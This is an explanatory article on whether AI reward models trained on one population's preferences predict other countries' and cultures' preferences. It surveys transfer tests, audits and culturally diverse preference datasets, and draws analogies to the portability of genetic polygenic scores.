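That ratio doesn't measure portability, because the texts differed as well as the readers. Four annotators judged the English texts and seven others judged the Chinese ones, and the Chinese prompts followed Chinese literary conventions. The ratio is also uninformative for the ordinary reward models, but for a different reason. A model that explains almost nothing in its home population has almost no accuracy to lose in another, and a ratio of two numbers near zero is meaningless. Researchers can measure portability only on questions where the model works well for at least one population.

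### Three audiences for jokes

A study of humour tested every model on every audience, a full comparison that cultural research lacks. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, wanted to predict which of two jokes people find funnier. They used three sets of comparisons: votes on Reddit, judgments by workers hired through Scale AI, and choices by visitors to the website Humor Arena. For each pair, a language model compared the jokes on up to 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humour. A simple regression then estimated how much weight each audience gives each feature, much as in the simplified reward model with readable features.

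| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

For each audience, the most accurate model was the one trained on that audience's choices. The model trained on Reddit had the highest accuracy on its own audience but was close to useless on the others. The model trained on Scale AI's workers had the lowest accuracy on its own audience, but it carried over fairly well and was more accurate on Reddit than on the workers themselves. High accuracy on a model's own audience therefore doesn't indicate how well the model will carry over to others.

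Reading along a row can mislead. The Scale AI model explains more than twice as much variance on Reddit's choices as on Scale AI's own, so its relative accuracy, as geneticists define it, is above two. That probably means only that the Reddit choices are easier to predict. Reading down a column avoids this problem because every model is scored on the same choices. On Reddit's choices, the Scale AI model explains 55% as much variance as Reddit's own model. On Scale AI's choices, the Reddit model explains only 2% as much as Scale AI's own model.

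Different tastes alone cannot produce this asymmetry. If both audiences judged the same jokes and both models had learned their audience's tastes perfectly, the share lost would be the same in each direction, because the correlation between two audiences' preferences is the same whichever one comes first. Here the jokes and the labels also differed. A Reddit joke can collect votes because it appeared at the right time and many people saw it, so a model that learns to predict votes may be learning about Reddit rather than about humour. Annotators in two countries could produce a similar asymmetry if they work through different companies with different instructions.

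### A full train-by-test design

A proper test would have a table like the one for jokes, with countries instead of websites. It would need

- the same prompts and responses everywhere, in translations that bilingual people have checked;
- the same number of annotators and choices from each country for training;
- new annotators from every country for testing, including the home country;
- the same starting model each time, with several training runs, since Oh and colleagues found a spread of up to 1.5 points between runs;
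- some repeated pairs, to measure label reliability.

Bilingual annotators could judge half the pairs in each language. If their choices change with the language, part of any gap between countries is due to translation.

The choice of countries matters too, since a plot of accuracy against cultural distance needs countries at many distances. Some evidence suggests that such a plot would show a trend. *Cultural Compass* (2023) tested how well software that detects offensive language works on data from another language. It found that measures from surveys of cultural values consistently improved predictions of which transfers would succeed. Offensiveness probably depends on culture more than most chatbot requests do, so the trend for reward models could be weaker.

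Suppose that researchers run the test in the US and India and get the following invented results.

| Trained on | Tested on Americans | Tested on Indians |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 71.8% | 64.9% |
| Indians | 64.4% | 66.3% |

The American model loses seven points in India. In variance explained, it goes from 40% to 20.5%, a relative accuracy of 0.51. But some of this loss is due to noisier labels in India, where even the Indian model reaches only 66.3%. Dividing within each column removes the effect of noise in the test:

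ratio in India = variance explained by the American model / variance explained by the Indian model = 0.205/0.24 = 0.85

The equivalent ratio in the US is 0.192/0.40, or 0.48. The two ratios differ because the American model has learned its own population's tastes better, perhaps from cleaner labels. This raises the ratio in India and lowers the one in the US by the same factor, so it cancels out when they are multiplied:

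ρ² = √(0.85 × 0.48) = 0.64

The effect correlation is therefore 0.8. Differences in taste reduce the American model's explained variance in India by 36%, and noisier labels account for the rest of the drop. The calculation assumes that everyone judges the same pairs and that each model's mistakes are unrelated to the other country's tastes. The second assumption could fail if both models inherit a bias, such as one toward long answers, from the same starting model.

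### How many choices the test needs

When a model is right 60% of the time, 500 independent choices measure its accuracy to within about 4.3 points, with 95% confidence. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 9,200 choices. With 500 choices in each country, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is almost six points, so a test of that size could only just detect a drop from 70% at home to 63% abroad, which would halve the variance explained.

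Comparing two models on the same people takes fewer choices than comparing two countries, which is another reason to read down the columns. At around 60% accuracy, measuring the gap between two countries to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 choices from each. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, one version of the OpenAssistant model was right and the other wrong on about 19% of pairs. At that rate, measuring the gap between two models to within one point takes about 7,300 choices.

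All of these numbers assume independent choices. If each annotator makes many choices, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × c

where m is the number of choices per annotator and c is the correlation between the model's successes on two choices by the same person. With 20 choices each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and 9,200 choices become about 18,000 from 900 people. For six countries, that makes 108,000 test choices, still fewer than the comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. The same test choices serve every model, so adding a country adds one set of annotators and not a whole new round of testing.

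Researchers could also learn more from each prompt by asking several people in each country to judge it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied three datasets in which many people rated whether the same texts were offensive. Two people agreed 63 to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same demographic group changed this by at most 3.1 points. Telling language models about the annotators' backgrounds barely improved predictions of individual ratings. It did improve predictions of a group's average rating, because averaging removes much of the personal variation that hides small group differences.

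A three-point gap in agreement can reflect a sizeable difference in taste. Suppose that, in pairwise choices, two people from the same country agree 66% of the time in either country, and two people from different countries agree 63% of the time. The bell-curve formula then gives an effect correlation of 0.82. A reward model that had perfectly learned one country's shared taste would lose about a third of its explained variance in the other. Researchers can calculate this without training a reward model, but they need enough people from every country to judge the same pairs.

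Community Alignment is the existing dataset closest to meeting this requirement, although its ten annotators per prompt are too few if they are spread over several countries. Zhang and colleagues also collected a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with six in PRISM. That is useful for studying individual tastes, but more people with fewer conversations each would be better for comparing countries.

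## Audits: whose opinions and norms released reward models favour

Transfer tests need new choices from annotators in many countries. An audit is cheaper because it can reuse answers people have already given, for example in opinion polls. The auditor uses a finished reward model to score every possible answer to a poll question, then checks whose answers the scores resemble.

### Turning scores into opinions

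Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used the softmax function to turn a reward model's scores into the shares of an imaginary population:

share choosing answer a = exp(r(a)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

With only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If a reward model scores the answers "good", "neither" and "bad" at 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%.

The next step is to compare these shares with a group's actual answers, say 50%, 30% and 20%. For answers with a natural order, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. The formula for agreement is

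agreement = 1 − distance / largest possible distance

In the example, the average person would have to move 0.275 steps out of a possible 2, so agreement is 0.86. For answers without an order, Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares only the shares.

Agreement depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as on which answers the model favours. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 would keep the answers in the same order but lower agreement to 0.72. A model that gave all three answers the same score would get 0.85, almost as much as the original model. Its agreement with another group, split 80%, 15% and 5% across the three answers, would be only 0.63. A model that scores all answers equally therefore appears to favour groups whose members disagree with each other.

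### Seven models and 60 groups of Americans

Elle audited seven publicly available reward models, all from 2023, so newer models may lean differently. On the PRISM data, overall agreement ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the largest of three OpenAssistant models. Agreement varied more between models than between demographic groups. Part of the range may only reflect how widely each model's scores are spread. PRISM also has one annotator per prompt, so it is a poor guide to how a whole group would answer any one question.

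The results are clearer on OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each reward model, Elle ranked 60 demographic groups by how well the model's scores matched each group's answers. The rankings were similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among supporters of different parties, but only 0.30 among ethnic groups and 0.05 between citizens and non-citizens. On PRISM, the correlations for individual traits were mostly lower, from 0.08 to 0.66.

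The best-matched Americans were Southerners with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who supported neither main party also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

It is too early to conclude that reward models favour Southern opinions. A model that scores all the answers about equally is a poor match for groups whose members agree with each other, and people with extreme political views probably agree more than most groups do. If all seven models scored the answers this way, they would rank the groups in much the same order whatever opinions they had learned. Researchers could check this by running the same comparison with a model that gives every answer the same score.

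Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a demographic description to the prompt. One version described the person, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third included a survey question about the trait and its answer. In most cases, the models matched the target group better without any of these additions. So telling one of these models that a user lives in India probably would not have made it much better at predicting Indian preferences.

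The audit also tested the models for stereotyping and found no consistent direction of bias across them. When comparing a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant sentence, the model UltraRM preferred the stereotyped one for every demographic group, while several others showed little preference.

The Mexican results of Oh and colleagues suggest that matching a group's poll answers is different from predicting its choices between chatbot responses. A reward model learns from whole responses to users' requests, which look little like a bare poll answer such as "a somewhat good thing".

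### Norms in ten cultures

Other audits use responses that fit one culture and not another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind Community Alignment, built one such benchmark, CARB, in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. It has 8,576 questions about ten cultures, each in the local language. The questions cover everyday customs, values, safety, and language, including idioms. Their sources include a reference work on customs, the World Values Survey and collections of toxic prompts.

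For each question, a strong language model wrote the correct response using notes about the culture. Language models of varying ability wrote the wrong responses using notes deliberately mismatched to the culture. The reward model must pick the correct response from four, so random guessing scores 25%. Human annotators checked 200 sets of responses per culture and agreed with each other more than 80% of the time.

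The table shows three of the ten highest-scoring models. Qwen3-235B is a general language model prompted to act as a judge, while the other two are ordinary reward models.

| Language | Qwen3-235B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4% | 78.1% | 75.3% |
| Chinese | 81.4% | 74.9% | 71.9% |
| Thai | 79.8% | 73.6% | 68.6% |
| Vietnamese | 78.4% | 69.9% | 64.3% |
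| Japanese | 78.1% | 76.6% | 73.6% |
| Russian | 78.0% | 71.5% | 69.9% |
| Korean | 76.4% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Spanish | 72.0% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| English | 71.5% | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Arabic | 69.9% | 67.6% | 66.9% |
| Average | 76.5% | 73.0% | 71.0% |

The Skywork model, the best of the ordinary reward models, scored higher in German and Japanese than in English, and about eight points lower in Arabic. But each culture has its own questions, so the German score may be higher because its questions are easier.

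Comparing two models on the same questions controls for their difficulty. The Skywork model scored 4.4 points higher than Qwen3-235B in English but lower in all nine other languages, by as much as 8.5 points in Vietnamese. INF-ORM was 6 points ahead in English and 14 behind in Vietnamese. The two ordinary reward models therefore have a relative advantage in English that the raw scores don't show. Some of it may come from a single topic, since generative models such as Qwen3-235B did unusually badly on the English language questions.

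Even a perfect score on CARB would not prove that a reward model predicts local preferences. Its correct answers come from reference material, not from choices by people in Thailand or Germany. Those people may disagree with the reference or prefer a different response for other reasons. The benchmark also groups countries by language, so Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian culture all fall under Arabic. Questions about values, where preferences should matter most, were the hardest, and scores on them varied widely between cultures.

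### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A reward model can pick the right response without recognising the custom it describes. To test this, Zhang and colleagues edited 100 responses each about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. One edit changed the cultural content, which should have changed the score. The others removed the name of the culture, translated the response or reworded it, and should have had little effect.

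Suppose a response says Chinese wedding guests give money in a red envelope. Changing red to white, the colour for funerals, makes the advice wrong, but deleting "Chinese" does not. If the deletion changes a reward model's score more than the colour change does, the model is using the culture's name as a proxy feature.

Of the ten models tested, the best ordinary reward model and the two best generative ones reacted mainly to the content. The other seven reacted more to the surface changes. The paper's abstract describes reliance on surface features as a general problem of reward models, but only the weaker models showed it in this test.

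CARB scores seem to predict how well a language model trained with a given reward model will do on cultural tasks. The researchers trained a language model with each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting models on these tasks. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in performance, while scores on a translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10%. A good score on a translated general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will suit people in other cultures.

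### Unstated norms and stated preferences

Users rarely spell out the norm that applies to their situation. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favour culturally fitting behaviour when the question only implies the norm. Seven general reward models each chose the best of 8 or 16 responses from the same language model. The table shows the average quality of the chosen responses and the range across the seven models.

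| Benchmark | Random choice | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormCompass (scale from 1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.61 to 3.82 | 3.60 to 3.83 |
| CultureForest | 56.9 | 55.3 to 56.7 | 54.5 to 56.2 |

On NormCompass, a set of 222 situations that Yuan and colleagues built, the reward models improved little on random choice. On CultureForest, an existing benchmark, all seven did worse than random choice, and worse with 16 responses to choose from than with 8. More responses should help a model whose scores favour behaviour that fits the norms. Here they made the average choice slightly worse, so the scores must have favoured something that conflicted with the norms.

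The drop below random choice was small and depended on which language model wrote the responses. When Qwen3-8B wrote them and there were eight to choose from, all seven reward models did slightly better than random choice. Both benchmarks also used AI systems for grading. On NormCompass, the AI judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but its cultural blind spots could still affect the results.

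A smaller test suggests what the reward models favoured. For each of 71 situations, the researchers wrote one response that followed the norm, one that was vague about it and one that broke it, all similar in style and length. General reward models were often good at ranking the response that followed the norm above the vague one, but much less reliable at ranking it above the one that broke the norm. In one case, a worker in Germany receives a farewell gift from colleagues, and the norm is to open it in front of them. General reward models preferred a response that suggested thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private.

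The reward model seems to have made this mistake by using politeness as a proxy feature. It doesn't seem to have applied an American norm to Germany, since many Americans would also open the gift on the spot. A reward model can therefore fit local norms badly without favouring any other country's norms.

Reward models also struggle when the prompt makes the preference clear. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 sets of four responses that differed in style, such as how formal, concise or technical they were. Each response had its own prompt, written to make that response the best fit. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop.

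The highest pairwise accuracy was 70.0%, and the highest rate of picking the right response out of four was 49.3%. Both are well above chance, so the models respond to the preferences in prompts, but they often choose the wrong response. The test used only English, language models wrote all the responses, and cultural background was not one of the differences tested. Still, a reward model that doesn't respond to a request for simple language may also not respond to a mention of the user's country.

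Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice. The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy put the four responses in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B did so 16% of the time when ranking all four at once. An audit that relies on one wording may therefore measure the effect of that wording. Elle used a single format for the main results and checked others on one survey question, where the order of the answers stayed the same.

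All the ordinary reward models in these audits are public. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the reward models they use to train their chatbots, so outside researchers cannot audit those models in this way.

### "Love" or "freedom"?

The studies so far compare finished reward models that differ in many ways at once. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined one possible source of these models' leanings, the language model that developers turn into a reward model. This base model has learned from vast amounts of text before developers train it on any annotator's choices.

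The researchers take a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and rank possible one-word answers by the reward model's scores. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had ranked a model's entire vocabulary this way. A reward model built on Google's Gemma put versions of "Love" at the top, while one built on Meta's Llama put versions of "Freedom" there, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

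To measure values from such rankings, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary from psychology. It lists words related to agency (individual goals and achievement), such as "success" and "skills", and words related to communion (relationships with others), such as "friends" and "family". They compared the median ranks of the two kinds of word in ten leading reward models, some built on Gemma and some on Llama, across 54 versions of the question.

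When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The differences were medium-sized.

The Llama-based models favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, as both families placed more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-ranked words. The Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the top ten, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

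The researchers found the same difference in the language models themselves. Before training on human preferences, Llama gave agency words relatively higher probabilities than Gemma did, and Gemma gave relatively higher probabilities to communion words.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the word's score is

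½(p + q) × log(q/p)

The logarithm alone is a poor measure because it can be huge for nonsense words that neither model would write. Multiplying by the average probability prevents this. If p is 10% and q is 60%, the score is 0.63. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion, the logarithm is almost four times as large, but the score is practically zero. The team compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap tended to be larger for bigger models.

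### How much preference data it takes to shift the lean

Christian and colleagues tested whether annotators' choices could override the base model by training reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma on the same data with the same settings. When they used about 77,000 preference pairs from one dataset, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. When they varied the amount of data from another source, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

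Other comparisons suggest that even this may not be enough. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the other two remained after more than 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from other researchers, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may also have preserved its leanings.

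For comparison, Oh and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on at most about 2,600 pairs per country, judging by the size of their test sets, which is probably too few to remove such a leaning. But the 100,000 pairs came from general-purpose datasets, which probably contain few comparisons between freedom and love. Far fewer pairs might shift the leaning if their responses differed in the values at issue.

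One-word answers are a narrow test, since a reward model's preference for the word "freedom" may have little effect on how it scores advice about a family dispute. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens (words or parts of words), but these are still much shorter than a normal response.

### Did the annotators cause the lean?

A reward model's annotators, candidate responses and base model can each lead it to favour some opinions and norms over others, and an audit of the finished model cannot separate their effects. Some reward models have no human annotators. Starling, one of the seven models Elle tested, learned from choices made by an AI system.

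Christian and colleagues varied both the base model and the preference data. Changing the base model had a lasting effect, while switching between the two preference datasets made little difference. Both datasets were broad mixtures, and neither was meant to represent the people of a particular country, so the small effect of switching them doesn't show that annotators hardly matter. We can infer little from it about what would happen if Indian annotators replaced American ones.

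Researchers could separate the annotators' influence from the base model's by repeating the earlier test with American and Indian annotators on a second base model. Suppose an audit converts the scores for a question about coping with grief into shares, and the religious answer gets the following shares, which are invented for this example.

| Base model | American choices | Indian choices |
|---|---|---|
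| Gemma | 40% | 55% |
| Llama | 30% | 45% |

Changing the annotators moves the share by 15 points with either base model, and changing the base model moves it by 10 points with either set of annotators. If the developer had released only the Gemma model with American choices, an auditor would see a share of 40% and could not tell how much of it came from the annotators. The test also works only if labels are similarly reliable in the two countries, because noisy choices would leave the reward model closer to its base model.

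A lean may also reduce accuracy only slightly. If a reward model gives half a point too much to any response that mentions freedom, the extra half point changes its choice only when one response mentions freedom, the other doesn't, and their scores are otherwise within half a point of each other. Such pairs may be rare in requests for help with a spreadsheet and common in questions about whether to move away from one's parents. Developers could use an audit to find the topics where a lean is likely to matter, then collect choices on those topics from people in the countries they want to serve.

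## Corrections that change the data

Geneticists can make a polygenic score more portable by recruiting participants of more varied ancestry or by reading more variants in each participant's DNA. Recruitment helps when a variant hardly differs between the current participants, because the study then learns little about its effect:

variance of the estimated effect ≈ σ² / (2N × p(1 − p))

Here N is the number of participants, p is the allele's frequency and σ² is the variation in the trait that the variant does not explain. If an allele has a frequency of 0.1% in Europe and 50% in another population, 4,000 people from that population provide as much information about the allele's effect as a million Europeans.

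Reading more variants reduces the loss from linkage, because a score that contains the causal variant no longer needs a proxy for it. Oselu, Isewon and colleagues explain in *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (2026) that proxies are least reliable in African populations, where variants stay correlated over shorter distances. But the extra variants help only if the software uses them. PRS-CSx, a program that combines studies from several populations, uses a standard list of about 1.3 million variants by default.

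In *Power of inclusion*, Tanigawa and Kellis (2023) used the UK Biobank to measure how much diverse training data improves polygenic scores. They trained one set of scores on 237,055 people of varied ancestry and another on the same number of Europeans, so sample size could not explain the difference. Across 60 traits, the diverse sample raised accuracy in people of African ancestry by 48.9% on average. Even this large gain would raise a relative accuracy of 22% to only about 33%.

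The gain was far larger for neutrophil counts, where the European sample had been nearly useless. A version of the method that also let effects differ by ancestry explained 11.5% of the variance in people of African ancestry, compared with 9.0% for the best score for white British people. Only 1.49% of the training participants, roughly 4,000 people, had African ancestry. The Duffy-null variant is probably the main reason for the gain, since a few thousand people are enough to estimate a large effect if their genotypes differ at the variant.

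### Asking a model for different answers

Adding participants to a genetic study also adds new variants, but adding annotators leaves the set of responses unchanged. Since a reward model can't learn the weight of a feature that hardly varies, developers have to vary the responses as well as the annotators. Varied responses can also separate features that usually occur together, such as citations and correctness, so the model can learn which of them people care about.

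In the Community Alignment paper, Zhang and colleagues measured how little ordinary responses vary. They had language models answer each of their everyday survey prompts four times, as developers do when they collect preference data. On average, the four responses included at least one with traditional values 15% of the time and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably help.

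The researchers then asked for all four responses at once and instructed that they "represent diverse values". They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, even though the instruction mentioned neither. For example, when a user said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o's four ordinary responses all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one response suggested working on the task for five minutes, while another said that life isn't all about productivity.

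Generating more ordinary responses would be a slow way to get the same variety. Suppose four responses have a 15% chance of including at least one traditional response. If each response is independently equally likely to be traditional, that likelihood is about 4%. Raising the chance of getting at least one to 60% would then take 23 responses per prompt, far more than an annotator could sensibly compare.

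### Can a model learn from the varied responses?

To test whether this variety matters for learning, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets from the PRISM prompts. The first had four ordinary responses from Llama 3.3, the second had PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third had four responses from Llama 3.3 when told to represent diverse values. A GPT-4o-based judge picked the response in each set that best fitted a target value, such as traditional values.

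The researchers used these choices to adapt two Llama models in four ways:

- showing the model ten examples in its prompt;
- fine-tuning it on the chosen responses;
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself and so skips the separate reward model;
- reinforcement learning, with the judge's verdicts as the reward.

The judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model moved no closer to the target value. The table shows the DPO results for the smaller Llama model.

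| Target value | Llama, ordinary responses | 21 models, ordinary responses | Llama, varied responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Across all four methods, win rates on ordinary responses were mostly near 50% and never above 68%. On the varied responses, the three methods that retrain the model mostly reached about 70 to 90%, but only 55 to 70% for secular-rational values. The fourth method, putting examples in the prompt, helped much less, except with self-expression values. The varied responses gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. Using one model with a better instruction was more effective than using 21 models.

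The obvious objection is that the same AI judge chose the training responses and graded the results. Zhang and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a model can learn the judge's preferences from a given set of responses, whatever those preferences are. The judge was the same for all three datasets, so its mistakes can't easily explain why two of them failed and the third worked. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge agreed with them 85.8% of the time for traditional and secular values and 78.3% of the time for survival and self-expression.

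This defence works for the comparison between datasets. It doesn't show that a model would learn human preferences equally well, because people weigh many features at once and sometimes contradict themselves, while the judge used one value at a time. Zhang and colleagues call their positive result weaker than their negative one, since they tested only Inglehart and Welzel's two scales. Those scales hardly separated the five countries the team surveyed, so learning them may help minorities within each country more than it helps a model carry over between countries.

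Part of the improvement probably comes from cleaner labels. When the judge rated several ordinary responses as equally traditional, the researchers picked the winner arbitrarily, so many of the training labels were noise. Human annotators who had to choose between four nearly identical answers would also produce noisy labels.

The earlier formula for the accuracy of a comparison gives an estimate of the benefit of more variety. Suppose ordinary training pairs vary by 25 along the direction of religious values and λ is 100. Training then removes 25/125, or 20%, of the initial uncertainty about how much people want a religious response. With four times as much variation, it removes 100/200, or 50%. Collecting four times as many ordinary comparisons would have the same effect but take four times as much of the annotators' time.

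A language model told to give diverse responses can only produce the kinds of diversity it associates with the word. *CommunityBench* (2026) instead uses real comments from Reddit. The researchers removed near-duplicates, looked for comments that were relevant to the request but unlike each other, and mixed popular with unpopular ones and positive with negative ones. Annotators therefore see opinions that people actually hold, though only people who post on Reddit.

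### What Community Alignment can measure

Zhang and colleagues used the new instruction to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries as their survey, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. For the first message of each conversation, annotators saw three varied responses and one ordinary one. For later messages, all four responses were varied. Each feature of the dataset helps estimate a different part of the accuracy loss.

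| Feature of the dataset | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Responses that express different values | Weights on features that ordinary responses hardly vary in (the allele frequency term) |
| Annotators in five countries | Agreement in weights between countries (the effect correlation) |
| Comparisons in several languages | Whether a proxy feature works equally well in each language (the linkage term) |
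| At least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts | How much of people's taste is shared, which limits an ordinary reward model's accuracy (part of the label reliability term) |
| A median of 67 comparisons per annotator | Stable personal taste, as opposed to noise (the rest of the label reliability term) |

Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing. These explanations could help researchers distinguish what people wanted from what was merely correlated with it.

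The effect correlation is harder to estimate than it appears from the table. Translators produced the French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions of the prompts, but Llama generated the responses, so people in different countries may have judged different answers to the same question. The cleanest comparison may be between Americans and the Indians who worked in English, if they saw the same responses, but it leaves out Indians who are more comfortable in Hindi.

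Label reliability is also difficult to measure without repeat judgments. Zhang and colleagues checked for carelessness. During training, 9.4% of tasks had only one relevant response, and the team removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality checks. These checks raise reliability, but they don't measure how often an attentive person would change their mind. Researchers can partly estimate this by testing how well a person's earlier choices predict their later ones. The dataset has enough choices per person for this analysis. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), a study of individual differences in taste, uses 200 of the dataset's English-language annotators, with a median of 225 pairs each.

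Recruitment fell short of the researchers' aims. Even annotators working in Hindi or Portuguese needed some English, because the instructions were in English. In India, 69% of annotators were men and only about 15% had no education beyond secondary school. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers later selected 2,215 annotators who roughly match their countries' populations in age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance education.

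The choice of topics may also hide differences between countries. The prompts that many people judged deliberately avoid politics, health and human rights, where countries may disagree most. Annotators could raise these topics in their own conversations, but usually only one person judged each set of those responses.

### Turning survey answers into comparisons

PLURAL, the dataset by Agarwal and colleagues, replaces annotators with existing survey answers. The answers come from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. For the first release, the researchers sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about facts or personal habits.

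A language model then received a person's demographic details and answers to one group of questions. It wrote five situations in which that person might ask a chatbot for advice, each with one short response that fits the person's answers and one that goes against them. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred response advises against it. A second step expanded the responses into the kind of answer a chatbot would give.

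Agarwal and colleagues report a total of about 500,000 comparisons, but 2,000 people, 41 groups of questions and five situations give only 410,000. They checked 50 comparisons by hand and found 98% faithful to the survey answers. Some details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

The researchers used DPO to train a separate version of a Llama model for each of five countries. They tested each version on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to compete with coworkers for a promotion. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, and they compared the averages with each country's scores in GLOBE, an older survey of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%.

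The survey answers seem to help beyond the effect of the extra training. For India, Agarwal and colleagues also generated data from invented Indian personas, using the same two steps. With about 5,000 comparisons from each source, the personas reduced the error by 7.0% and the survey answers by 18.1%.

However, most of the improvement was not specific to a country. On the seven-point scale, training lowered the error for India from 1.30 to 0.94. The five trained models differed from each other by only 0.09 on average, while the countries' profiles differ by 0.49. If the model trained on Japanese data is 0.09 away from the one trained on Indian data, its error for India is at most 1.03. Training on Japanese data would then have produced at least three quarters of the improvement for India. This may be because people in all five countries differ from the original model in some of the same ways.

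Human evaluators also favoured the trained models. When 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared them with the original model, the estimated probability of choosing the trained model's response was 0.66. It was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could be due to chance. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the overall probability was 0.57, which was not statistically significant.

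These figures measure which response evaluators considered more typical of values in their country, not which they preferred themselves. One Japanese evaluator commented that society values harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Agarwal and colleagues also asked which response better matched the evaluators' own values, but left those answers out of their analysis because the samples were too small to represent whole countries. Those answers would be more useful for studying portability, since a reward model has to predict what people choose for themselves. The researchers selected the 36 dilemmas where the two models' scores differed most, so evaluators would probably choose PLURAL's responses less often on a random sample of requests.

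### Ratings from native speakers

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, collected human judgments for a dataset of 3,490 questions about culture (mostly Chinese, Arab and Japanese) and about 31,700 responses. The topics include social norms, everyday common sense and proverbs. Some questions came from existing datasets. Native speakers wrote others after searching social media for accounts of culture shock, which describe customs that people rarely mention at home because everybody knows them.

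Native speakers rated each response from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted their culture. Only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators gave most of the ratings. A second group rated responses to a sample of the questions, and its ratings correlated with the first group's at about 0.9 in each culture. This agreement suggests that a few people can reliably judge what fits a culture. It is weaker evidence that a few people are enough for judging personal taste, and two people can hardly represent the Arab world.

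The researchers paired the highest-rated response to each question with the lowest-rated one and used DPO to train four language models on these pairs. An AI judge then scored the models' answers to new questions out of 10. Llama's score on Chinese culture rose from 3.8 to 4.9, the largest relative gain, while Mistral's on Japanese culture stayed at about 2.3. In Japanese, all four models did better after training on CARE than on a translated general-purpose dataset with about 17 times as many pairs. A small set of relevant comparisons can evidently help more than a large set of unrelated ones, at least when the test resembles the training questions. On two outside benchmarks, training with CARE helped in most cases but not on one of the Arabic tests.

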